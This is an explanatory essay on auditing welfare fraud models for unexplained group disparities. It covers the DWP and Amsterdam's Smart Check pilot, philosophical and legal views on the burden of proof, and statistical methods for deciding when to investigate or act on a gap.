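IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP is also testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making the decisions. DWP reviewed 1.15 million claims between August 2022 and March 2025 under its existing methods, and in 2024–25 only 20% of the reviewed claims were incorrect. A precision gap in that programme could affect many more people than one in the advances model.

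### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to send to investigators. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 inputs that did not include nationality, gender or age. As Lighthouse Reports found, the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants very differently:

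| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Base rate implied by these figures | 47% | 60% |

The figures seem to come from the data used to train and test the model, because their base rates are high. More than half the cases in that data were "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

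Chance could explain the precision gap, but not the difference in false positive rates. The published percentages, given to two decimal places, can all be correct only if there were at least 345 non-Dutch and 1,599 Dutch applicants. With those minimum numbers, the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 14 points for the precision gap and from about 9 to 27 points for the difference in false positive rates. More applicants would narrow both intervals.

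The direction of the precision gap also depends on the population being assessed. If 7% of each group needed investigation and the model's error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 11% for Dutch applicants and 9% for non-Dutch applicants, reversing the gap. The model would then flag non-Dutch applicants more often and be right about them less often. Under the robust outcome test, this pattern suggests a lower threshold for flagging non-Dutch applicants. The test is inconclusive on the original data.

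The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected precision because it considered it mainly a measure of the model's efficiency.

To check the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women.

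The city then reweighted the training data. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not deserved it, the city did the reverse. This weakened the link between migration background and suspicion in the data the model learned from. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. But the precision gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

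### Why did the bias change direction?

In mid-2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The model increased the number of investigations but was not noticeably better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Lighthouse Reports calls the worse performance "difficult to attribute".

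Chance may explain part of the reversal. Suppose men and women each submitted 800 applications. If the model wrongly flagged about 15% of all applicants, the 95% interval for the women's ratio of 1.22 would run from roughly 0.96 to 1.54, which includes 1, the ratio that means no difference. If it wrongly flagged 30%, the interval would be about 1.05 to 1.42. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, because the gap reversed for both sex and nationality.

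The threshold was probably too low. The model was trained on data in which most cases deserved investigation, but it then scored applicants who deserved it much less often. This would account for the extra investigations, but it is less clear why a low threshold would reverse the bias. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could easily have raised the threshold.

Reweighting could have overcorrected for nationality, especially if the original disparity was smaller among the new applicants. That plausibly explains the change between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but it doesn't directly explain the change between men and women, because the city didn't try to correct for sex.

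The labels could explain both changes. The city acknowledged that deciding what was "investigation worthy" involved subjective judgment. Experts made that judgment in the earlier test, when nothing depended on it, while staff in the pilot made it on live applications. The pilot's pattern also matches the one the city had found among its caseworkers. If pilot staff more readily cleared women and Dutch nationals, flags on those groups would look wrong more often, regardless of how the flags were made. This is only a hypothesis, but the city could have tested it with a blind review of a sample of the pilot cases.

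The population had also changed, because the training data came from people officials had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered all incoming applications. The available figures can't separate this explanation from the others. Even the city's earlier results were uncertain, because when Lighthouse Reports asked it to rerun the analysis, it could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases.

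### Continue or stop?

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating". He and some colleagues wanted another 12 months to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said a pilot that showed enormous bias would have been "very difficult to justify".

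DWP had stronger evidence of unequal treatment, at least for older claimants, but only Amsterdam stopped. Part of the reason is that a flag in Amsterdam could lead to an intrusive investigation, while a DWP flag on an advance usually meant a short delay. DWP would also have had to withdraw a working system, whereas Amsterdam was ending a trial. Dutch politicians also had reason to be cautious because the national government had earlier wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the cabinet resigned over it in 2021.

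Human review, which DWP called the "ultimate safeguard", doesn't explain the difference, because Amsterdam had it too. According to *Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam's entry in a public register of algorithms, one employee checked each flag, another investigated and a third made the decision. The city still did not consider the pilot's results acceptable. Its view seems the better one, because people who are wrongly flagged go through the review even when it clears them.

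The two bodies also placed the burden of proof differently. DWP kept its model because it did not see enough evidence of unfair treatment, while Amsterdam dropped its model because it could not show that treatment was fair. DWP's approach would be easier to defend if it had published its counts, a diagnosis and a deadline for closing the gaps. Amsterdam was far more open and shared its code and results with journalists.

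Ending the Smart Check pilot did not make Amsterdam's welfare checks fair, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, described the choice as "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. It could have kept studying the model without letting it affect applicants, by scoring old applications and having experts review them, as it had done before the pilot.

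## When should an unexplained gap be treated as unfair?

DWP and Amsterdam both had to act on gaps they could not explain, but they started from opposite presumptions. Choosing between those presumptions requires a view of what makes a gap unfair, which philosophers disagree about, and a rule for who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Is one standard for everyone enough?

On one view, unfairness lies in how a system treats people, so a precision gap wrongs nobody if the scores are accurate for both groups and everyone faces the same threshold. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, defends this view with a thought experiment. Everyone holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and people are randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor reads each coin and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. The predictor uses the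 best possible information and ignores the rooms, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone.

Its precision can still differ between the rooms. Suppose half the coins in room A have a 70% chance of heads and half a 30% chance, while in room B the chances are 60% and 40%. The base rates are equal, since on average half the coins land heads in each room. But predictions of heads are right 70% of the time in room A and 60% in room B, the same gap as in the running example. Hedden concludes that fairness doesn't require equal precision or any of the other standard statistical criteria, except possibly calibration.

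*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* takes a similar position. Goel, one of its authors, argues in the abstract of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, that forcing error rates to be equal can harm the groups it is meant to protect. Equalizing precision can also harm people. Suppose the gap in the running example comes from the mixture of strong and weak cases described earlier, under a single threshold. To raise group B's precision to 70%, the agency would have to drop about 67 of group B's 80 weak cases while still investigating all 160 weak cases in group A. People in group A could fairly object that the agency was investigating them on evidence it ignored in group B.

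*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden by Hertweck and three co-authors, who argue that statistical criteria may matter for predictions about people even if they don't matter for coins. Their reason is that a coin's chance of heads is a fact about that coin, whereas a person's score usually comes from data about other people. Someone whose unrecorded circumstances make fraud very unlikely can therefore get the same score as a likely fraudster with a similar record.

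The reply weakens the analogy without showing that precision must be equal. It shows that a single threshold is an adequate defence only if the agency made a reasonable effort to get the scores right. Goel accepts something close to this, warning in the same abstract that calibration "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable". Auditors who hold this view can't reach a verdict from the 70% and 60% alone. They also need to know how accurate the scores are near the cut-off and which useful inputs the agency chose not to collect.

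### Do unequal burdens need justifying anyway?

On a different view, the agency owes a justification to anyone who faces a higher risk of a needless investigation, even if nobody applied a double standard, because it chose to run the system and benefits from it. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, discusses a similar position, that decision-makers should sometimes treat people alike despite real differences between them, if those differences result from past injustice. Suppose people in group B hold several part-time jobs because employers have shut them out of permanent ones. The agency did not cause that, but it could still pay for a more careful reading of complex files before it sends anyone to a claimant's home.

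Precision is an imperfect measure of this burden. In the running example, the system wrongly flags 3% of everyone in group A and 4% of everyone in group B, so group B bears more of it. But suppose the system had flagged only 50 people in group B and been right about 30 of them. Precision would still be 60%, but only 2% of group B would face a needless investigation, compared with 3% of group A. An auditor who objects to unequal burdens should report wrong flags as a share of each group alongside precision.

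Some complaints about burdens involve no comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes both comparative and non-comparative complaints in the literature. The 40 people in group B and the 120 in group A whom investigators visited for no good reason may all object to the visits themselves. The agency could close the precision gap by lowering its precision for group A to 60%, but it would then wrongly flag 160 people in that group, 40 more than before.

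Critics of this view can fairly object that almost every policy burdens some group more than another, so agencies would never finish justifying their policies. The demand is manageable if smaller burdens require less justification. An agency should need much less justification for sending an extra letter than for making an extra home visit.

### Who decides what counts as an explanation?

Both views assume that auditors can first explain a gap and then judge it. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that the two steps are not separate. To ask whether a decision would have been different if only a person's race had changed, a researcher has to choose which other facts about the person to hold fixed, and that choice depends on what race is and why discrimination is wrong. In 2020 the philosopher Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann similarly argued that some features that a causal model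 treats as effects of sex are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a given society.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari make the moral choice explicit in their definition of fairness. A decision rule is unfair, they argue, when people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes don't have equal prospects of benefit or harm. The running example passes or fails depending on which features those are:

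- If a complex file justifies a higher risk of a needless investigation, the system passes, because flags on each type of case are wrong equally often in both groups.
- If only breaking the rules justifies an investigation, everyone who has followed them should run the same risk. Assuming the system missed nobody, that risk is 3.2% in group A and 4.3% in group B, so it fails.

The same choice arises in public debate. The Commission on Race and Ethnic Disparities, in its *Foreword, introduction, and full recommendations* (2021), rejected the claim that racism caused higher death rates from COVID-19 among Black and South Asian people in Britain. It attributed them mainly to greater exposure to infection, because members of these groups more often lived in crowded or deprived areas and worked in riskier jobs. That may correctly explain how people caught the disease, but it rules out unfairness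 in society only if the reasons they lived and worked there are acceptable.

Whether a gap counts as explained depends on which factors auditors accept. Audits are still useful, because once auditors have stated those factors, the data determine how much of the gap they account for. In the running example, case type accounts for all ten points whether or not anyone thinks it should count. Auditors should not report that the gap is "explained" and leave readers to assume it is justified. They should list the acceptable factors before they see the results and give a reason for each. If staff create complex files by asking group B for extra documents, case type should not be on the list.

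### "Explain or reform"

Agencies have to act before philosophers agree on which gaps are unfair, and often before anyone knows what caused a gap. The *Lammy Review* (Lammy, 2017), an inquiry for the British government into how the justice system treats ethnic minorities, proposed a rule called "explain or reform". If an agency can't give an evidence-based explanation for an apparent disparity between ethnic groups, it should introduce reforms to address it. Under this rule, critics don't have to prove discrimination, and the agency can't wait indefinitely for someone to find the cause.

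The UK government adopted a softer version, "explain or change". Its *Lammy review government response* said officials would assess disparities "and then decide whether and how changes need to be applied". Its *Response to David Lammy Review* promised to make every effort to understand disparities and then to tackle them. But if officials may decide whether to change anything, failing to explain a disparity no longer has an automatic consequence.

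Four years later, the Commission on Race and Ethnic Disparities took a different approach, putting unexplained disparities in a separate category with no duty attached. It wanted anyone alleging institutional racism to show that an institution had treated people differently because of their ethnicity. It argued that treating every disparity as racism weakens accusations that are true, and discourages people from minorities by suggesting that society is against them.

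The Commission was right that a disparity alone doesn't prove racism, but Lammy's rule doesn't imply otherwise. An agency can reform a practice without admitting to discrimination, just as a manufacturer can recall a product before finding the defect. The weakness of the Commission's approach is that an agency can leave a gap classed as unexplained for years. The Commission did recommend that public bodies be open about algorithms that affect significant decisions, which would at least help outsiders look for causes.

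"Explain or reform" is hard to apply when an agency doesn't know the cause of a gap, because it may not know what to reform. A correction can also be followed by a new gap in the opposite direction, as happened with Amsterdam's reweighting. Until the agency knows more, it is safer to reduce the harm of wrong flags, for instance by asking for a document before visiting someone's home. The rule also needs a limit on which gaps trigger it, because an agency that had to explain or reform every apparent gap among thousands of subgroups would spend most of its time on gaps that arose by chance.

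### How courts assign the risk of not knowing

Courts have to decide cases even when nobody can establish the cause. In *Essop*, the claimants had to show that the test caused their disadvantage, but not how. European law went further for employers who conceal how they make decisions. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid workers in the same grade the same basic wage plus individual supplements. ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991), a report of the case, describes the criteria for the supplements as "known only to employer". Among 157 workers, men earned 6.85% more than women on average.

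In 1989, the European Court of Justice held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, the employer must prove that the system isn't discriminatory. Workers must first show that women earn less on average among a relatively large number of employees. This is fair because only the employer can examine the system. Beale makes a related point in a paper on burdens of proof, noting that the employer often holds the information needed to prove a group's disadvantage.

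The argument applies well to an agency that withholds its model's inputs or outcome data. It is weaker if the agency gave auditors everything and they still found no cause, because secrecy no longer explains their failure to find one. The argument also needs strong enough statistics. In *Specialarbejderforbundet i Danmark v Dansk Industri* (1995), the court required "significant statistics" showing an appreciable difference in pay before the employer had to justify it. With 100 flags in group B and an interval that just includes zero, the agency in the running example could argue that the burden of proof never shifts to it.

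The Danfoss judges also assumed, in effect, that base rates were equal. They reasoned that if supplements for the quality of work consistently went less often to women, the employer must have misapplied the criterion, since it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. That is a sensible presumption about the quality of women's work, but a fraud auditor can't presume that every group has the same rate of overpayments. Even when base rates are equal, precision can differ, as in the coin example.

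The U.S. Supreme Court addressed the problem of unmeasured factors in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986). North Carolina's agricultural extension service had run separate branches for Black and white staff until 1965. In a regression comparing employees with the same job title, education and length of service, Black employees earned $331 a year less than white employees in 1974. Lower courts rejected the analysis because it omitted other influences on pay. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that omitting a variable normally affects how much weight an analysis deserves, not whether a court may consider it, and that claimants need to show only that discrimination is more likely than not. The service had said that many factors affect pay, but had not shown that accounting for them would remove the gap.

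Schachtman Law's *Confounding in the Lower Courts* objects that leaving out a confounder can make a regression invalid and meaningless. Case type in the running example shows that this can happen. But an agency that suspects such a factor usually has the files to check. The agency also has a reason to check, because under *Bazemore* it can't defeat the evidence merely by mentioning unmeasured factors.

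### Disparate impact and the American retreat from it

US employment law also allows claims that don't allege intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employer required a high school diploma or a passing test score for jobs in which neither was significantly related to performance, and both requirements excluded more Black workers. The Supreme Court held that this could be unlawful even without an intention to discriminate, a principle known as disparate impact. As the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out, a case now has three steps:

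1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective practice with less impact.

The worker therefore loses if nobody can tell what caused the disparity, and the employer loses if nobody can tell whether the practice is necessary. The U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (2008) makes an exception for processes whose elements can't be separated for analysis, which a court may treat as a single practice. This helps when a system can't be taken apart, but auditors in the running example could examine each component and still found nothing. If a gap arose because the agency combined two individually fair rules, a claimant in a similar employment case would do better to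 challenge the combination.

The choice of measure would be another obstacle. Disparate-impact cases usually compare how often a practice selects or rejects each group, and the system flags 10% of both groups, so this comparison would show no disparity. A claimant would have to persuade the court that the relevant harm is a needless investigation.

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact liability since President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. The order seeks to end such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", according to McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding*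 (2026) reports that four other departments followed between May and July 2026. The health department did so on 24 July, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).

Lending and housing rules are changing too. Under an April rule, the consumer finance regulator will no longer use disparate impact in credit cases (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). Two organisations sued over that rule on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). In January, the housing department proposed removing its own disparate-impact regulations (HUD, 2026).

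In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the employment regulator's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. Under its approach, employers would have to show only that a practice is rational and serves a valid business purpose, while workers would have to prove that the practice itself, rather than some outside factor, caused the disparity. Workers would therefore bear most of the risk when the cause is unknown. The regulator has since moved to withdraw the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

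The office's main argument is that fear of liability leads employers to make decisions by race. Its example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. Audits carry the same danger, since an agency that has to remove a gap quickly may set a different threshold for each group without finding out what is wrong. But many remedies don't depend on anyone's group, such as a second review of every complex file. The danger is a better reason to choose such remedies than to stop asking employers to justify their practices.

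The opinion doesn't change the statute. As the National Law Review explains, workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, the federal employment law, and under many state laws. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The federal departments that dropped disparate impact said that data on unequal outcomes can still help prove intentional discrimination. An American employer with an unexplained gap therefore faces less risk of federal disparate-impact enforcement, but the gap can still be evidence of discrimination.

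### How much evidence is enough?

A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence falls short, but not how much evidence is enough. Philosophers discuss that question as the problem of inductive risk. Anyone who accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence may be wrong, so the evidence required should depend on how much harm each error would do. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that a scientist needs much stronger evidence to conclude that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than to conclude that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

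Suppose that after all their checks, the auditors in the running example think there is a 40% chance that a correctable fault causes the 10-point gap. The agency could have a second caseworker read all 500 flagged files before anyone acts on them, at £6 a file. Assume that this would prevent the ten extra wrong flags in group B if there is a fault, and achieve nothing otherwise. The review is worth its cost if

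probability of a fault > cost of the review / harm it would prevent

| | Home investigation | Reminder letter |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from one needless flag | £1,000 | £3 |
| Harm from ten extra wrong flags | £10,000 | £30 |
| Cost of the review | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Probability of a fault needed | 30% | No probability is high enough |

For home investigations, the agency should start the review now, because 40% is above the 30% it needs. For reminder letters, it should keep monitoring the gap, even though the evidence is the same.

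The answer depends heavily on the value placed on a needless investigation. If that value were £500, the agency would need a 60% probability, and the review would no longer be worthwhile. The answer also depends on the number of flags. If a letter system raised 100,000 flags in group B, the same gap would mean 10,000 extra needless letters and £30,000 of harm, so a one-off £3,000 repair would be worthwhile at a probability of 10%.

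It would be wrong for staff to flag group B on weaker evidence because they disliked its members, even if the only result was a letter. The calculation is for deciding what to do about a gap whose cause is unknown. An agency can act on a 40% chance of a fault without announcing that its system is unfair.

### Does this let values decide the facts?

In the example, the possible harms changed the probability needed for action but left the probability of a fault at 40%. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, similarly argues that values may properly affect how much evidence someone demands but are not themselves evidence. An auditor who raised the 40% to 80% because home investigations are distressing would be open to the objection that auditors who consider harms will find unfairness wherever the stakes are high.

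Using a fixed standard of evidence also involves value judgments. Jacob Cohen, the statistician who popularised the target of 80% power, paired it with the usual 5% threshold because he treated a false alarm as about four times as serious as a miss. The audit in the running example had a little under 50% power to detect a 10-point gap, so its chance of missing one was more than ten times its chance of a false alarm. That balance is hard to defend when a miss means needless home investigations.

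In 1956 Richard Jeffrey proposed that scientists report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Auditors should follow this advice as far as they can, because elected officials have a better claim to decide how much a needless home visit matters. But auditors still have to make some judgments. Before they can report a probability of 40%, they have to decide whether the case records are reliable enough to use and when to stop looking for confounders, and mistakes in those decisions also do harm. They can deal with this by publishing the counts, the probability and the assumed costs separately, so that someone who puts the cost of a needless visit at £500 instead of £1,000 can redo the calculation.

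## What follow-up work is worth doing, and when can it stop?

Each explanation for the gap in the running example predicts something that at least some of the others don't. The table lists the easiest test of each explanation. Several need only records the agency already holds.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Cheapest test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in the sample | The gap shrinks in new flags | Follow up more flags on group B | The gap stays near 10 points and its interval excludes zero |
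| Chance in training | The gap changes size or direction when developers retrain the model | Retrain with new random seeds and test on the same labelled cases | The gap hardly moves |
| Unrepresentative audit sample | The sample has a different mix of cases from the agency's full log | Compare the two | The mixes match |
| Different spread of risk, one standard | Flags just above the threshold are correct equally often in both groups | Compare those flags | Group B's are correct much less often |
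| Hidden confounder | The gap shrinks within each type of case | Compare the groups within a few types chosen in advance | The gap is just as large within each type |
| Biased labels | Reviewers who don't know anyone's group reverse more decisions in one group | Blind review of closed files | Their corrections leave the gap unchanged |
| Selective labels | Caseworkers set aside weak flags more often in one group | Investigate a random sample of the flags they set aside | Including those flags leaves the gap unchanged |
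| Unequal handling by staff | Staff ask group B for more documents in similar cases | Interview staff and claimants, then check dates in the files | Requests are equally common in both groups |
| A model that works less well for group B | It also misses a larger share of group B's true cases | Check a random sample of unflagged people | It catches the same share in both groups |
| A biased component or combination | The gap shrinks when auditors remove the right parts together | Remove parts singly and in pairs | A search that finds most planted faults finds nothing |

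A result in the last column is evidence against one explanation, but it doesn't show that another is correct. If blind review closes 4 points of the 10-point gap, the auditors still have to explain the other 6.

### Designing the tests

A larger sample should consist mainly of flags on group B. As calculated earlier, the auditors need about 320 of these for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. They should report the new flags separately from the first 100, in case they noticed the original gap only because chance had made it large.

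A blind review requires removing names, addresses and other clues to group membership from the files. In the earlier example of biased labels, reviewers who read 50 confirmed files from each group would reverse about seven decisions in group A and none in group B. If the two groups had equal error rates, a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. Reviewers should also read some cleared files, because wrongly clearing people in group B would lower its recorded precision too.

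The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests in *Statistical accuracy*, part of its audit toolkit, that several people label the same cases independently and compare where they differ. This reveals ambiguous cases and careless reviewers, but not a bias that all the reviewers share.

Checking a sample of unflagged people lets the agency estimate how many true cases the system missed, which the audit's original counts don't show. Suppose the agency checks 300 unflagged people in each group and finds 15 true cases in group A (5%) and 30 in group B (10%). Scaled up to all unflagged people, this means the system missed about 180 true cases in group A and 90 in group B, so it caught 61% of the true cases in group A but only 40% in group B. Group B's base rate would be 15%, against 11.5% for group A, so a lower base rate could not explain its lower precision.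 (The 5-point difference in the rate of missed cases has a 95% interval of about 1 to 9 points.) But 555 of the 600 people checked would have done nothing wrong, so a review of existing records is much easier to justify than 600 home visits.

Comparisons within types of case are only convincing if the auditors choose the types beforehand. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, describe a procedure for this in tests of language models. They fix a list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long, and search one part of the data for properties linked to errors. They shuffle the properties among the examples to learn how large a difference chance can produce. They report a pattern only if it also appears in the other part of the data, in the same direction and with a difference of at least 10 points. In one simulation with no real patterns, this last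 check cut the chance of a false report from 23% to 8.5%.

The procedure easily found a large difference that Repantis and colleagues had built into a test, in which the model failed 65% of questions needing a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. It found nothing on two public benchmarks, but when they simulated audits of the same sizes (115 to 160 examples), they confirmed true differences of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. Auditors with 100 flags in group B should plan two or three comparisons and expect to detect only large differences.

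Retraining tests are also noisy. Developers who want to know how removing an input changes the gap can train the model with and without the input using the same set of random seeds, so that less of the difference comes from chance. Young and Matthews similarly compared patients by pairing answers that a language model had produced from the same case and seed.

A few interviews can reveal explanations that nobody has listed. If a problem affects 30% of the people wrongly flagged in group B, interviewing ten of them at random gives a 97% chance of reaching at least one person it affects. Interviewing only people who complained would give a less reliable picture. But interviews are poor evidence of how much of the gap a problem causes, so when several claimants describe being asked for the same payslip twice, the auditors should count repeat requests in both groups' files.

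### Which test comes first?

The auditors should start with the checks that take almost no effort, such as comparing their sample with the full log. Following up more flags can then distinguish chance from other causes, but it can't tell biased labels, a biased component and a difference in case mix apart, because the gap would persist under all three. After that, blind review is usually a better next step than an even larger sample, because it separates biased labels from most of the alternatives.

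After that, auditors can sometimes save money by running a cheaper test first, even if it checks a less likely explanation. Suppose there is a 25% chance that biased labels are the cause and a 40% chance that a missing input is. A blind review of 100 files costs £600 and would detect biased labels 80% of the time. Collecting the missing input and rebuilding the model costs £6,000 and would detect that problem 70% of the time. If the auditors stop once they find the cause, starting with the review costs £5,400 on average, compared with £6,432 for starting with the rebuild.

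The review comes first because it costs £600 and has a 20% chance of finding the cause, or about 33% per £1,000. The rebuild costs £6,000 and has a 28% chance, or about 5% per £1,000. Ordering tests by this ratio gives the lowest average cost if there is a single cause and each test can detect only one explanation. The ratio doesn't show whether either test is worth doing.

### Could the result change the decision?

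A study is worth paying for only if it might lead the agency to act differently. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a correctable fault, which would do 100 units of harm if left and cost 30 to fix. Leaving it costs 40 on average, so the agency should fix it now for 30. A study that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not there is a fault, changes the calculation:

| | Study reports a fault | Study reports no fault |
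|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result | 44% | 56% |
| Probability of a fault afterwards | 73% | 14% |
| Expected cost of leaving it | 73 | 14 |
| Cost of fixing it | 30 | 30 |
| Better choice | Fix | Leave |

The expected cost with the study is 0.44 × 30 + 0.56 × 14.3, or about 21, so the study is worth up to about 9 units. With a perfect study, the agency would pay for the repair only when there was a fault. The expected cost would then be 12, so no study of this question can be worth more than 18 units.

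If each unit is £100, these figures match the home investigations in the previous section, where a £3,000 review might prevent £10,000 of harm. The £600 blind review would be worth doing if it were right 80% of the time about whether there was a fault. The £6,000 rebuild would not be worth doing, however accurate, unless the system will flag many more people who would also benefit from the answer.

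Even a free study isn't worth doing if no result could change the agency's decision. Suppose a study is right 80% of the time. If the probability of a fault were 80% beforehand, a report of no fault would lower it only to 50%, and the agency should still pay for the repair. If it were 5%, a report of a fault would raise it only to 17%, and the agency should still leave the system alone. With these costs, the study can change the decision only if the probability beforehand is between about 10% and 63%. A study that is right only 60% of the time can't change the decision even if that probability is 40%.

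The same calculation shows when to stop. If the first study reports a fault, the probability is 73%, and a second study of the same quality is worth nothing. If the first reports no fault, a second is worth at most about 3 units. If both report no fault, the probability is 4%, and a third is worth nothing. (This assumes that the studies make independent mistakes.)

Delay can also make a study a bad choice. Suppose the 100 units of harm build up evenly over ten months and the study takes three. Even if the study were free, waiting for it would lead to an average loss of 30.8, slightly more than the loss from fixing the fault immediately. An agency that wants to study a serious gap for several months therefore needs a way to reduce the harm in the meantime.

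### Setting a tolerance and watching new data

Before they see more results, the auditors also need to decide how large a gap would be acceptable. ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* advises organisations to set tolerances for their chosen measures, procedures for investigating larger variations, and limits above which they should stop using the system. In the running example, the agency might accept a gap of up to 5 points, investigate anything larger and suspend the system above 15. It should also specify whether each limit applies to the estimate or to the interval, because the estimate of 10 points falls between the two limits but its interval runs from below 5 to above 15.

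New flags arrive every week, and auditors will want to recheck the gap as the data come in. Repeating an ordinary significance test this way raises the chance of a false alarm. If the groups' precision is equal and auditors test at the 5% level ten times as the data accumulate, they have almost a 20% chance of reporting a gap at some point. If they keep testing indefinitely, they will eventually report one.

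*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by imagining a gambler who bets that the system is unfair. The method can be applied to precision.

1. The gambler starts with £1.
2. Before seeing the next pair of outcomes, one from each group, the gambler chooses a stake, λ, between −0.5 and 0.5, using only past results.
3. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(a − b), where a is 1 if group A's flag was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and b is the same for group B.
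4. The auditors report a gap if the gambler's wealth reaches £20.

If precision is equal, the gambler gains nothing on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching £20 to 5%, no matter how often the auditors look or when they stop.

Suppose the true precisions are 70% and 60% and the gambler always stakes 0.2. The gambler's wealth grows by a fifth when only group A's flag is correct and falls by a fifth when only group B's is. After 100 pairs, the gambler would typically have about £3. Reaching the £20 target would take about 275 pairs on average, although some audits would need twice as many. The fixed sample calculated earlier needed 356 flags in each group for 80% power. In practice, the gambler has to learn a good stake along the way, which takes more data.

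To allow for a tolerance, ε, the auditors subtract it from the difference in each bet. They run one bet in each direction and raise the target to £40. If the true gap is Δ, the average number of pairs needed grows no faster than

1/(Δ − ε)² × log( 1/(α(Δ − ε)²) )

where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm. With a true gap of 10 points, a tolerance of 5 points makes this figure almost five times as large as it would be with no tolerance.

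Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on credit, census and insurance data, comparing true positive rates rather than precision. Repeated ordinary tests gave far too many false alarms. Halving the significance level at each look prevented this when conditions were stable, but usually took longer than betting to detect a real difference. The betting method also remains valid if auditors change how they sample cases partway through, provided they know each case's chance of selection and weight the case accordingly. An agency could therefore begin checking more complex files without restarting the audit.

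The betting test can show that a gap exceeds the tolerance, but it can't show that the gap is small. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) uses a test that can end in either verdict. After each case, the test compares how well the data fit a gap above the tolerance and a gap below it. It reports a violation when the data fit a gap above the tolerance about 16 times better, and compliance when they fit a gap below it about five times better. If neither happens before the data or the budget runs out, the result is inconclusive. The paper describes these thresholds as practical ones without a proven error rate, so the betting test gives a stronger guarantee against false alarms.

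The experiments tested models that predict income, with a tolerance of 5 points and a budget of 4,000 cases. When men's and women's flag rates differed by 17 points, the test detected the violation after about 200 cases on average. When they differed by 9 points, it took about 2,400, and at least a quarter of audits were inconclusive. When true positive rates differed by about 8 points, at least 70% of audits were inconclusive.

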